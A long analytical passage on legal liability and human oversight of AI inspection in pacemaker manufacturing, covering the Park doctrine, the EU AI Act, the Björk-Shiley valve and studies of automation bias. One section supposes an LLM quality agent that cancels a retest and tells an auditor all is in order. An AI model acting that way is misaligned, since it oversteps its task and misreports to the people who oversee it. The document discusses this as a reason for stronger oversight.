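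The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the law could punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

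In *United States v. Park* (1975), the court explained what that relation was. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. FDA found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again at a second inspection. Park was fined $250, although he said he had relied on a subordinate to deal with the problem. Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* explains that the company's by-laws made him ultimately responsible for sanitation. The court held that an officer is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so.

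An officer can defend himself by showing that he could not have prevented the violation, because the court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not the impossible. Courts have been uneasy about sending people to prison without a finding of fault. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two officers of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak, but the judges who did so relied partly on findings that the men had been negligent. FDA reads the doctrine more broadly. According to its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), an officer can be guilty of a first offence without intent, knowledge or even negligence.

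In practice, prosecutors' restraint matters more than the powerlessness defence. If a cracked pacemaker that passes inspection through an expected miss is adulterated, the device maker's president could hardly claim he was powerless to prevent it, since he could have insisted on a stricter threshold or a second check. Prosecutors are still unlikely to charge him. Under the manual, FDA staff should consider whether a violation is harmful, obvious, serious and widespread, and whether it reflects a pattern or follows earlier warnings. A drift miss would meet some of these conditions, but it would not meet the last unless an auditor had warned about the missing retest rule and the head of quality had ignored the warning.

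The government's restraint in charging individuals has varied with the people in office. A year after *Park*, an FDA lawyer quoted in FDLI's *7th Annual Eric M. Blumberg Memorial Lecture* said that the agency did not, as a rule, recommend prosecuting a company without also charging the individuals responsible. An executive order of May 2025 calls for more restraint. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), strict liability offences are now "generally disfavored", and prosecutors should concentrate on people who knowingly break rules and cause significant harm. The order itself, the White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, objects that nobody could read all the regulations that carry criminal penalties. That objection is reasonable for an ordinary citizen, but less so for the president of a pacemaker company, whose business depends on knowing the device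 rules. National Law Review expects the order to have less effect in highly regulated industries for much the same reason, though it may still weaken *Park* cases. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* suggests that FDA may rethink which cases it sends to prosecutors. The statute and the Supreme Court's decisions remain in force, and a later president could revoke the order.

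Supporters of the doctrine can argue that only senior officers can make sure bad news reaches them, and that they won't bother if ignorance is an excuse. But a conviction may punish someone who deserves no blame. FDA can make ignorance harder to claim in a milder way. When a company keeps repeating its violations, the agency can ask for yearly audits by an outside expert and the chief executive's written certification that he or she has personally read the expert's report and that the company has made the corrections. If the certification is false, FDA can refer the matter for criminal investigation.

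### Europe's person responsible for regulatory compliance

Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in device regulation or quality systems, or four years of that experience. Small companies can use someone from outside the company who is permanently available to them. The case supplier doesn't need anyone in this role because it doesn't sell devices under its own name.

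The person must make sure that:

- the company properly checks that devices conform to the rules before releasing them
- the technical documents and the declaration of conformity are up to date
- the company monitors its devices after sale
- the company reports serious incidents to the authorities

These duties do not require the person to inspect every pacemaker. In the drift case, the person would have to explain why the device maker considered the supplier's AI an adequate check and how the company expected to learn about changes such as the new polish.

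Under the *Park* doctrine, an American prosecutor looks for someone who had the power to prevent the violation, whether or not that person understood it. In Europe, Article 15 requires someone who understands the regulations, but it doesn't require that person to control the budget or be able to stop a shipment. A company could therefore appoint a well-qualified employee whom its managers routinely overrule. The regulation bars the company from penalising the person for doing the job properly. It doesn't set a penalty for a person who fails in these duties, so any personal liability depends on national law.

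### The Björk-Shiley heart valve

Rules about names and signatures help only if the records are true. Shiley, a Californian company that Pfizer bought in 1979, made the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve, a disc held in place by two metal struts, one of which Shiley welded on. Testing Treatments' *Mechanical heart valves* explains that the company had changed an earlier design to reduce blood clots. But in some of the new valves the welded strut snapped, and the disc came loose.

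Surgeons implanted about 86,000 Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave heart valves. About 1% failed from metal fatigue, and such failures kill about 70% of patients, according to *Prediction of Failure in Existing Heart Valve Designs* (2007). These figures imply about 600 deaths. Shiley withdrew the valve in 1986, but in January 1994 Public Citizen's letter *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994) still urged FDA to warn patients again because of new evidence about how often some valves failed.

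The Australian journalist Ben Hills describes statements that former employees of the factory gave in support of a compensation claim in Sydney. They said that inspectors threw defective valves into barrels, and that other workers took valves back out, rewelded them, polished out cracks, changed the identification numbers and falsified the paperwork. One witness, Hamilton, said that for two years he had checked 25 of the roughly 700 valves leaving the factory each week and found a defect in a quarter of those he checked. If his sample was typical, about 175 defective valves were leaving every week. Shiley had denied any manufacturing problem with valves returned from Australia and suggested that the hospital might have damaged them.

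These claims come from witnesses for one side in a lawsuit. Hamilton's figure can't be the share of valves that were deadly, since far fewer than a quarter broke. Bad welding was also not the only cause. A metallurgical study, *Welding metallurgy's putative influence on Bjork-Shiley convexo-concave valve outlet strut failures*, found that 17% of the fractures had started outside the weld, and that one kind of irregularity in the weld metal was more common in valves that had not broken. Honest weld inspection would probably not have saved every patient, because the design itself put too much strain on the strut.

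In July 1994, Pfizer agreed to pay $10.75 million to settle the US government's claims that Shiley had misled FDA to get the valve approved. No court decided whether the claims were true, and the settlement did not establish which individuals were at fault.

If the witnesses were right, the records were worse than no records, because a valve with a new number and a clean inspection card looked as if someone had examined it and accepted responsibility for it. The false card protected whoever had handled the valve and could incriminate an inspector who had rejected it. It could also mislead doctors years later. Under a separate settlement with patients, a panel of experts studied the manufacturing records when it worked out who should have a valve replaced, weighing the risk of fracture against the risk of another heart operation.

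The case supplier could keep better evidence than a signed card. Its station can store a time-stamped picture of every weld, along with the score, the threshold and the model version. Since the model is locked, an investigator could run the same picture through it years later and check whether the score matched. If the record also names the line inspector, the station should log whether the inspector opened the picture and for how long, because the name alone shows only who was on shift.

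## What the law means by human oversight, and whether it covers inspection AI

A company can say that a human oversees its AI if someone approves every decision, watches and can step in, or reads the records at the end of the week. These arrangements protect patients to very different degrees. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, has a detailed article on human oversight, but it is unclear whether that article covers an AI that inspects pacemaker cases. American device law has no equivalent, although FDA came close to stating one in an April 2026 letter to a small drug maker.

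### Approval, supervision and review

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless the person intervenes. A well-known scale of automation puts the two one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a difference in kind. The supplier's factory supports their argument, because if the line inspector falls asleep, a station that needs approval stops, while one that allows a veto keeps passing cases.

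Someone who reviews a decision after it takes effect can change how the system makes future decisions but can't undo that one. If the supplier's engineers look at the rejects every Friday and notice something odd, they can order a retest, but the week's cracked cases may already be on their way to the device maker. If the supplier holds each batch until the review is finished, the reviewer can still stop it. Baum and Laux count this as live supervision with a delay, because the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long the review takes.

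Whether the label "human in the loop" applies also depends on the decision in question. The quality manager has to sign before a batch leaves the factory, so a human is in the loop when the batch is released. Nobody approves the verdict on each weld, because the station diverts or passes each case automatically. The supplier could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it has a human in the loop, even if no person has looked at a single weld.

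### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service, which in the example is the AI vendor. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the article as requiring the provider to enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do certain things. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists five such things.

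| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | At the weld station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it may miss 1% of cracks and that nobody has tested it on the new polish |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough | Remember that a thousand correct verdicts in a row don't make the next one correct |
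| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a defect score of 0.2 need not mean a 20% chance of a crack |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pull out a case that the AI has passed |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the station so that uninspected cases wait instead of moving on |

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each verdict. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads it as requiring that a human be able to override the system, whether or not one is present. Baum and Laux also place this kind of oversight on the loop, and add that the person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively. Article 14 requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, although the legislators could have written a similar rule for other high-risk systems. Under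 this rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

An auditor could test most of the abilities in the table by asking the line inspector what the miss rate is, or by watching somebody stop the station, but awareness of automation bias is harder to test. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty concerning this awareness is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the supplier controls how many images an inspector sees per hour and whether a manager complains when the line stops.

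The order in which the inspector sees things also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people whose judgement depends on what the machine shows them. An inspector who examines the weld before seeing the score is in the first group. One who looks only at a map of the areas the AI flagged is closer to the second, though both may have the same power to reject the case.

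### The people the supplier would have to assign

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the company that uses the AI under its own authority. In the example, the deployer is the case supplier, which would also be the provider if it had trained its own AI. The article's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

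Authority may be the hardest of these to provide in a factory. A line inspector may be able to override a verdict by rejecting one case, but can't stop the system if halting production requires a manager's signature. Competence depends partly on the vendor, because an inspector can't watch for the effects of new reflections if the vendor's instructions never mention them.

Other parts of Article 26 bear more directly on the drift miss. A deployer that controls the data going into the system must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The supplier controls how its welds look, so a change of polish plausibly falls under this rule. The deployer must also monitor the system as the instructions describe, and if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.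 It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which is a short time for a pacemaker that may fail after six years. (Other laws may require longer.)

### Is a factory station part of a pacemaker?

All these duties depend on whether the inspection AI is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need an assessment by an independent certifier before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, and a pacemaker needs a certifier's assessment. The dispute is over whether the inspection AI is a safety component of the pacemaker.

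The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the relevant rules in July 2026. Under the regulation, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which matter for inspection AI. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as quality control, but paragraph 1b brings back AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

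Paragraph 1a would exclude an AI that checks whether the logo on a pacemaker case is straight. It doesn't exclude the weld-inspection AI, because the supplier looks for cracks so that patients don't receive leaking pacemakers. But escaping this exclusion is not enough to make the AI a safety component.

The argument for including inspection AI begins with the wording of the exclusion. Legislators excluded only non-safety quality control, so they presumably thought that safety-related quality control could count. Paragraph 1b also refers to "AI systems" whose failure is dangerous, without repeating that they must be components of a product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, adds support. It counts false negatives and drift as failures, and letting a product remain in an unsafe state as endangering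 people. One of its examples of a safety function is detecting worn parts that could hurt somebody if they broke, which is very similar to finding a cracked weld.

The argument against covering inspection AI is that Article 6(1) still requires a safety component *of a product*. As with product liability, the camera station stays in the factory and never becomes part of the pacemaker. The same draft guidelines describe a safety component as an AI system that "is, or is intended to be, part of a product". The AI may be a separate download or a remote service, but it still has to belong to the product. The quality-control exclusion still has a purpose on this reading, because products can have quality-control functions of their own. The draft gives the example of software that monitors the quality of a service. Paragraph 1b opens by referring to paragraph 1a, so it may only limit the exclusion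 and leave the product requirement unchanged.

Article 25(3) of the Act also supports the narrower reading. It treats a product's manufacturer as the provider of an AI safety component if the AI is sold together with the product under the manufacturer's name, or if it goes into service under that name after the product is on the market. An inspection AI is used before the sale and stays in the factory, so it meets neither condition. This isn't conclusive, since an AI vendor could be the provider instead, but it suggests that the legislators had in mind AI that accompanies the product.

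Zanon Diaz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They assumed that every inspection covers at least one dangerous defect, and reasoned that an AI acting as a safety component in the manufacturing process of a Class III device is high-risk. They called this an "inferred classification" because neither the device regulation nor the existing standards mentioned automated inspection. The weak point in their reasoning is that the Act's definition doesn't mention the manufacturing process, which is not a product. They expected later standards to settle the matter, but the July 2026 amendments don't mention factory inspection of finished parts either.

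The narrower reading seems to fit the law's wording better, but it would leave out an AI whose mistakes can stop a pacemaker. The wider reading better fits the law's purpose, which is to control AI that could injure people. EU judges give weight to purpose, so a supplier can't safely assume that it would win on the wording.

Even on the wider reading, the supplier could point to its other safeguards. Under the draft guidelines, a failure must endanger people in the context of the product, and a theoretical possibility isn't enough. If every case goes on to a reliable leak test, a cracked case that the AI misses may never reach a patient. This argument would address the part of the definition about dangerous failures, but not the part about intended purpose, because the AI would still be intended to prevent a danger.

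Intended purpose depends largely on what the vendor writes in its instructions and sales material. A vendor might sell its software as general surface inspection and exclude medical uses in the small print. The European Commission states in the general part of the draft that such an exclusion fails if the rest of the marketing promotes the high-risk use. A pacemaker on the cover of a brochure, for example, would probably invalidate the exclusion.

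The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. None seems to have appeared by early December. The draft's examples of safety components are AI systems operating in products such as lifts, trains and gas appliances, so even one example about inspecting parts in a factory would do much to clarify whether inspection AI counts as a safety component.

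### The inspection station as a machine

The AI is a component of the inspection station, along with the camera, conveyor and diverter, and machinery is one of the products that Article 6(1) covers. The definition of a safety component doesn't require the people in danger to be near the machine, so an AI whose mistakes injure patients could arguably be a safety component of the station.

This route probably fails on the other condition, the independent assessment. EU machinery law requires that only for listed kinds of machine, including those in which "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function. Machinery law is concerned with people exposed to the machine. The Commission's draft gives the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot. The weld inspector does nothing to protect the person at the station, and a locked model hardly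 evolves. (Some may argue that any trained model counts as self-evolving, but the station would still need a safety function in the sense of machinery law.)

Even if the station did need an assessment, most of the AI Act would no longer apply to it directly. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products regulated mainly through their own safety laws. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also carry over the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The vendor would have to build a machine that somebody can oversee, but this route wouldn't require the deployer to assign somebody competent to oversee it, because Article 26 is not among the articles carried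 over.

| If the AI counts as | High-risk? | Article 14 | Article 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A safety component of the pacemaker | Yes | Applies directly | Applies directly |
| A safety component of an inspection machine that needs independent assessment | Yes | Reaches the machine through machinery law | Not among the articles carried over |
| Neither of these | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

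Medical devices remain in Section A, where the AI Act applies directly, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them as well. Regulation 2026/1744 lets the Commission limit particular requirements for Section A products whose own law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify them, and it may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The Medical Device Regulation has no article on human oversight, so it would be hard to argue that it already gives the same protection.

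### Why the date matters

The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the legislators first planned, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

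The Act will apply to an AI already in service by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A locked model installed in 2027 could therefore run for years without coming under the Act, and further units of the same type and model would be exempt too, as long as the design stayed the same.

This gives companies a reason not to retrain their AI. If the AI performs poorly on welds with a new polish, the supplier should probably retrain it on them. But retraining might count as a significant change in design, which would trigger all the high-risk duties. Some companies may prefer to keep an older model and lower its threshold, even if retraining would catch more cracks.

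Article 4 already applies to the supplier, whatever the status of its AI. It requires companies that provide or use AI to support their staff in learning about AI. Since July 2026 it has stated expressly that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Whether the wider reading would be better law

Manufacturers can argue that more rules would add cost without making devices much safer, because the device maker already has to control its suppliers and the inspection AI already needs validation. Zanon Diaz and colleagues note that the emerging AI standards imply keeping training images as quality records. They think the cost could become a barrier to using AI for inspection throughout a factory with thousands of inspection points. If AI finds more cracks than people do, that barrier would hurt patients. The legislators accepted part of industry's complaint, since Regulation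 2026/1744 states that the old definition risked classifying more AI systems as high-risk than the danger justified.

Critics of a narrow scope can argue that device rules do not cover the drift miss. According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, the standards associated with the AI Act call for regular reviews of even a locked model, checks on whether its input data have changed, and revalidation after a change in its surroundings. A retest before the new polish came in would very probably have prevented most of the 50 escapes. This is a strong argument for monitoring inspection AI but a weaker one for applying Article 14, because the benefit comes from retesting the machine rather than having somebody watch it, and a device maker could require the retest by contract.

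*Regulating AI Agents* makes a different criticism, that the abilities listed in Article 14 presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. The weld inspector gives one verdict at a time, so it is clear which decision a person would override. The supplier's quality agent, which runs on a language model, takes many small steps. By the time the quality manager reads that the agent closed a report, the agent may also have cancelled the retest and told an auditor that everything was in order.

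### The AI agents at Purolea

FDA has already dealt with a company that let AI agents do its quality paperwork. In October 2025 its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. They found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company had released finished products without testing them for microbes.

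FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) describes a drug company whose owner told investigators that she used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The AI had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. When the investigators pointed out that the company had sold its drugs without first validating the manufacturing process, the owner replied that she hadn't known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never told her.

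FDA did not accept this as an excuse. It treated the company's failure to review the AI's documents as a violation in itself and described its conduct as overreliance on AI. Purolea had stopped making drugs by then, but if it resumes and uses AI for quality work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

That is approval in advance, which is stricter than anything Article 14 would require of a weld inspector. But the letter rests on drug regulations, in particular the sections on the quality unit and production procedures. Those sections don't apply to pacemakers, which have their own quality regulation. A warning letter also gives the agency's view of one company's conduct and doesn't create a rule for other companies.

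A device maker would still be unwise to ignore the Purolea letter. ISO 13485 requires companies to review and approve quality documents before issuing them. If the contract binds the supplier to that standard, someone would have to approve any procedure the supplier's quality agent writes. For weld verdicts that no person reviews, however, FDA's guidance on production software recommends more testing. Nothing in the letter suggests that the agency wants a person to clear a million weld verdicts a year.

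The letter also shows a weakness in relying on human clearance, because the AI's worst mistake was an omission. A reviewer could have read every procedure it wrote, found no errors, and still not noticed that process validation was missing. An owner who had never heard of the requirement was especially unlikely to notice. An authorised reviewer also needs to know what the procedures should cover.

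### Europe's draft rules for medicines factories

In July 2025 the European Commission published more specific draft rules for AI in medicines manufacture, as a proposed Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice. It took comments until 7 October 2025. The draft is not binding, and any final version the Commission adopts may differ from it. The draft covers medicines and their active ingredients, not medical devices.

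For critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability, the draft allows only models that don't change in use and always give the same output for the same input. It rules out generative AI and large language models for these uses. Companies may use them for less important tasks if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable. If the supplier made syringes of vaccine instead of pacemaker cases, it could use its locked classifier to inspect them, but it could not use its quality agent in decisions about releasing a batch.

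The draft also deals with companies that test an AI less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Such a company would have to define that person's responsibilities and monitor their performance as it would for any other manual process. At the weld station, it could do this by mixing cases known to be cracked into the line inspector's work and counting how many the inspector catches.

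## Whether a human check makes an inspection line safer

The supplier's AI is expected to miss ten defects a year. A line inspector working alongside it could cut that number to two or raise it to about 60, depending on the inspector's powers. Which of the AI's decisions the inspector reviews, and whether the inspector may change a pass to a reject or a reject to a pass, matter more than whether an override exists.

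Engineers have good reasons to want a person on the line, since a person detects defects differently from a camera and a neural network. The AI judges a photograph taken under fixed lighting, whereas an inspector can tilt the case, move the lamp and perhaps see a crack that the photograph doesn't show. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, cites a 1993 study in which people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any of them alone.

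People can also notice defects that nobody has described to them, such as the black edges on Medtronic's weld seams. This may be the best reason to keep people involved, but it is hard to measure because experimenters usually tell participants which defects to look for.

An inspector who can stop the line can also keep later cracked cases from getting through. After the polishing change, about 1.2 cracked cases got past the AI each working day. Someone who noticed the odd shine on the first morning and halted the station would have prevented nearly all 50 escapes. Perfect rechecking during normal operation would take five years to prevent as many.

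Multiplying the AI's miss rate by a person's gives their combined miss rate only if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Supporters of a human check often make this calculation, concluding that an AI that misses 1% of cracks and a person who misses 20% should together miss only 0.2%. There are several reasons to doubt that the mistakes are unrelated.

### Four ways to use one inspector

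Suppose the AI also rejects 2% of good cases. Each year it passes 979,030 cases, including 10 cracked ones, and rejects 20,970, including 990 cracked ones. The table compares four ways of using the inspector.

| What the inspector does | Cases to examine | Share of them cracked | Cracked cases that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None | – | 10 |
| Rechecks every passed case and catches 80% of the AI's misses | 979,030 | 1 in 98,000 | 2 |
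| Rechecks every passed case but catches only 20% of the AI's misses | 979,030 | 1 in 98,000 | 8 |
| Reviews the rejected cases and wrongly releases 5% of the cracked ones | 20,970 | 1 in 21 | About 60 |
| Rechecks the 10,000 passed cases with the least certain scores, which include 8 of the 10 misses, and catches 80% of those | 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 | About 4 |

Having an inspector review the rejected cases could recover 19,980 good ones, worth about $400,000 at $20 each. But an inspector who misses 5% of the 990 cracked rejects would release about 50 of them, five times as many as the AI lets through by itself. If each released cracked case costs patients $30,000 on average, as in the negligence example, the supplier comes out ahead only when the inspector releases no more than about 13, or 1.3%. A supplier that wants its good cases back would do better to send the rejects for a leak test,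 which doesn't depend on eyesight.

Rechecking only the doubtful cases gives most of the benefit of a full recheck while covering about 1% of the cases. A full recheck takes 1,360 hours a year at five seconds a case. If only 10,000 cases are rechecked, the inspector could spend a whole minute on each and finish in 167 hours. However, this method relies on the AI's scores to identify the doubtful cases. If the AI gives a cracked weld the same score as a perfect one, the inspector never sees it, and a change such as the new polish could easily cause such confident mistakes.

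The supplier could also reject all 10,000 doubtful cases. Only two cracked cases a year would then get through, but the supplier would throw away 9,992 good ones. Compared with that rule, the inspector saves nearly $200,000 worth of good cases and lets one or two more cracked ones through. This may well be a sensible trade, but the reason to use the inspector is then to save money rather than to make the line safer.

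An inspector who can only reject pacemaker cases can't increase the number of cracked ones that get through, but one who can only release cases can't reduce it. The EU AI Act's power to disregard or reverse an output covers both rejecting and releasing. A supplier could therefore give its inspector a genuine override that makes its pacemaker cases six times as dangerous.

### Whether people and machines miss the same cracks

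The chance that a cracked case gets past both the AI and the inspector is

*P*(AI misses) × *P*(inspector misses, given that the AI missed)

If an automated system and a human inspector make mistakes independently, the inspector's miss rate is the same for defects the system missed as for any others. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that if one inspector finds 70% of defects, two independent inspectors should find 91% and three should find 97.3%. But Cymek warns that people who check the same thing can rarely be considered independent.

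An ordinary test of the inspector won't reveal the problem. Suppose ten of the year's 1,000 cracks are very faint, and the AI misses only those ten. An inspector who finds two of the faint cracks and 798 of the others scores 80%, as does one who finds eight of the faint cracks and 792 of the others. But eight cracked cases get past both the AI and the first inspector, while two get past the AI and the second.

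Faint cracks give both the AI and the inspector less information, so their mistakes are probably related. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, provides some evidence that people's misses depend on the target as well as on luck. People who saw the same search displays twice missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%), especially when it was hard to see. But these people were repeating their own mistakes, and a neural network may find different cracks difficult.

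Assuming that the inspector's errors are independent of the AI's does most harm when a supplier uses it to justify saving money elsewhere. A supplier that expects the inspector to catch 80% of the cracks the AI misses could accept a cheaper AI that misses 5% of cracks. Out of 1,000 cracked cases, the AI would miss 50 and the inspector would miss ten of those, the same number that escaped before. If the inspector catches only 20% of the AI's misses, 40 cracked cases escape, four times as many as before the supplier added the inspector and switched to the cheaper AI.

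People may also search less carefully once they know that someone or something else has already looked, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the task, after which it missed five defects. The students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for the students working alone.

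The students who worked with the robot still moved their viewing window over almost all of each board and took their time. They apparently looked at some defects without noticing them, so logging how long an inspector keeps each picture open would not detect this kind of inattention. But the loss was moderate. At these rates, an inspector would let through 3.4 of the AI's ten misses instead of 1.6, which is still much better than eight.

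The effect may also depend on what the second inspector sees. In Cymek's later experiments, pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one after the other. The second person spent less time searching when the first person's marks were visible, but showed no sign of loafing when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone. The supplier could easily apply this by hiding the AI's verdict until the inspector has recorded their own.

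### How well people find rare defects

Typical error rates in human inspection are 20% to 30%, according to See, Drury and colleagues, so an 80% catch rate is a reasonable starting point. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test in which 82 inspectors of nuclear-weapons parts examined 140 parts that included eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. If the supplier's inspector rechecked every passed case and rejected good ones at that rate, the supplier would lose about 343,000 good cases a year. At the costs assumed above, and ignoring wages, a full recheck that catches eight cracks is worthwhile only if the inspector wrongly rejects fewer than about 1.2% of good cases.

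Even 80% may be optimistic for someone rechecking what the AI has passed, because so few of those cases are cracked. At five seconds a case, the inspector would encounter one crack every 136 hours, and people who rarely find anything tend to miss what is there. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage check in 2005, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

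Much rarer targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Cracks among the cases the AI has passed are about 150 times rarer than that 0.15% threshold. If the inspector caught 27% of them, about seven would escape, and rechecking only the 10,000 doubtful cases would let about eight escape. People playing a game are not trained inspectors, but the result casts doubt on the table's 80% in both arrangements.

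Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people could tell a target from its background about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. At the weld station, an inspector might see a faint line and decide that it is a scratch because earlier ones always were. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. It also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect, and few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

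Inspectors' attention also wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). This explanation may not conflict with Caruso and colleagues', since someone whose mind is elsewhere can easily fall back on the usual answer.

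Automation can turn an inspector's active search into passive supervision, which makes attention harder to maintain, according to See, Drury and colleagues. Drury writes in the same paper that human detection becomes ineffective in mass production with about one defect per million parts. Manufacturers there look instead for signs that the process has changed, such as a shift in a part's average dimensions. The cases passed by the supplier's AI contain about ten cracks per million, so the same approach seems sensible for them.

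### When the inspector sees the AI's answer

Automation bias is the usual worry when the inspector sees the verdict first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

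In the supplier's factory, a fall from 80% to 20% would raise the number of escapes from two to eight. The experiment shows how strong the bias can be, but it probably can't predict the size of the effect at a weld station, because the radiologists had to choose among several grades, which is harder than saying whether there is a crack, and the researchers themselves decided what the wrong suggestions would be.

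Factory workers made the opposite mistake in a more realistic experiment. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker judged pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and saw the AI's quality score for every board. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect.

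| | Defective boards found | Good boards wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Workers who saw the score | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers who saw the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |

(The last column is calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.) Workers who saw only the score made the inspection worse than the AI working alone. Most workers who had the heatmap achieved a better balanced accuracy than the AI, but on average they found almost exactly as many defects. Their improvement came from rejecting fewer good boards.

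The published figures also explain why the heatmap group found no more defects than the AI. Of the 200 boards, the AI missed two defective ones and wrongly flagged three good ones. Workers with the heatmap corrected 96.9% of these five errors, so they must have caught the two missed boards nearly every time. But they found only 26 defective boards on average, so they must also have approved about two that the AI had correctly flagged. Workers with only the score must have approved four or five such boards.

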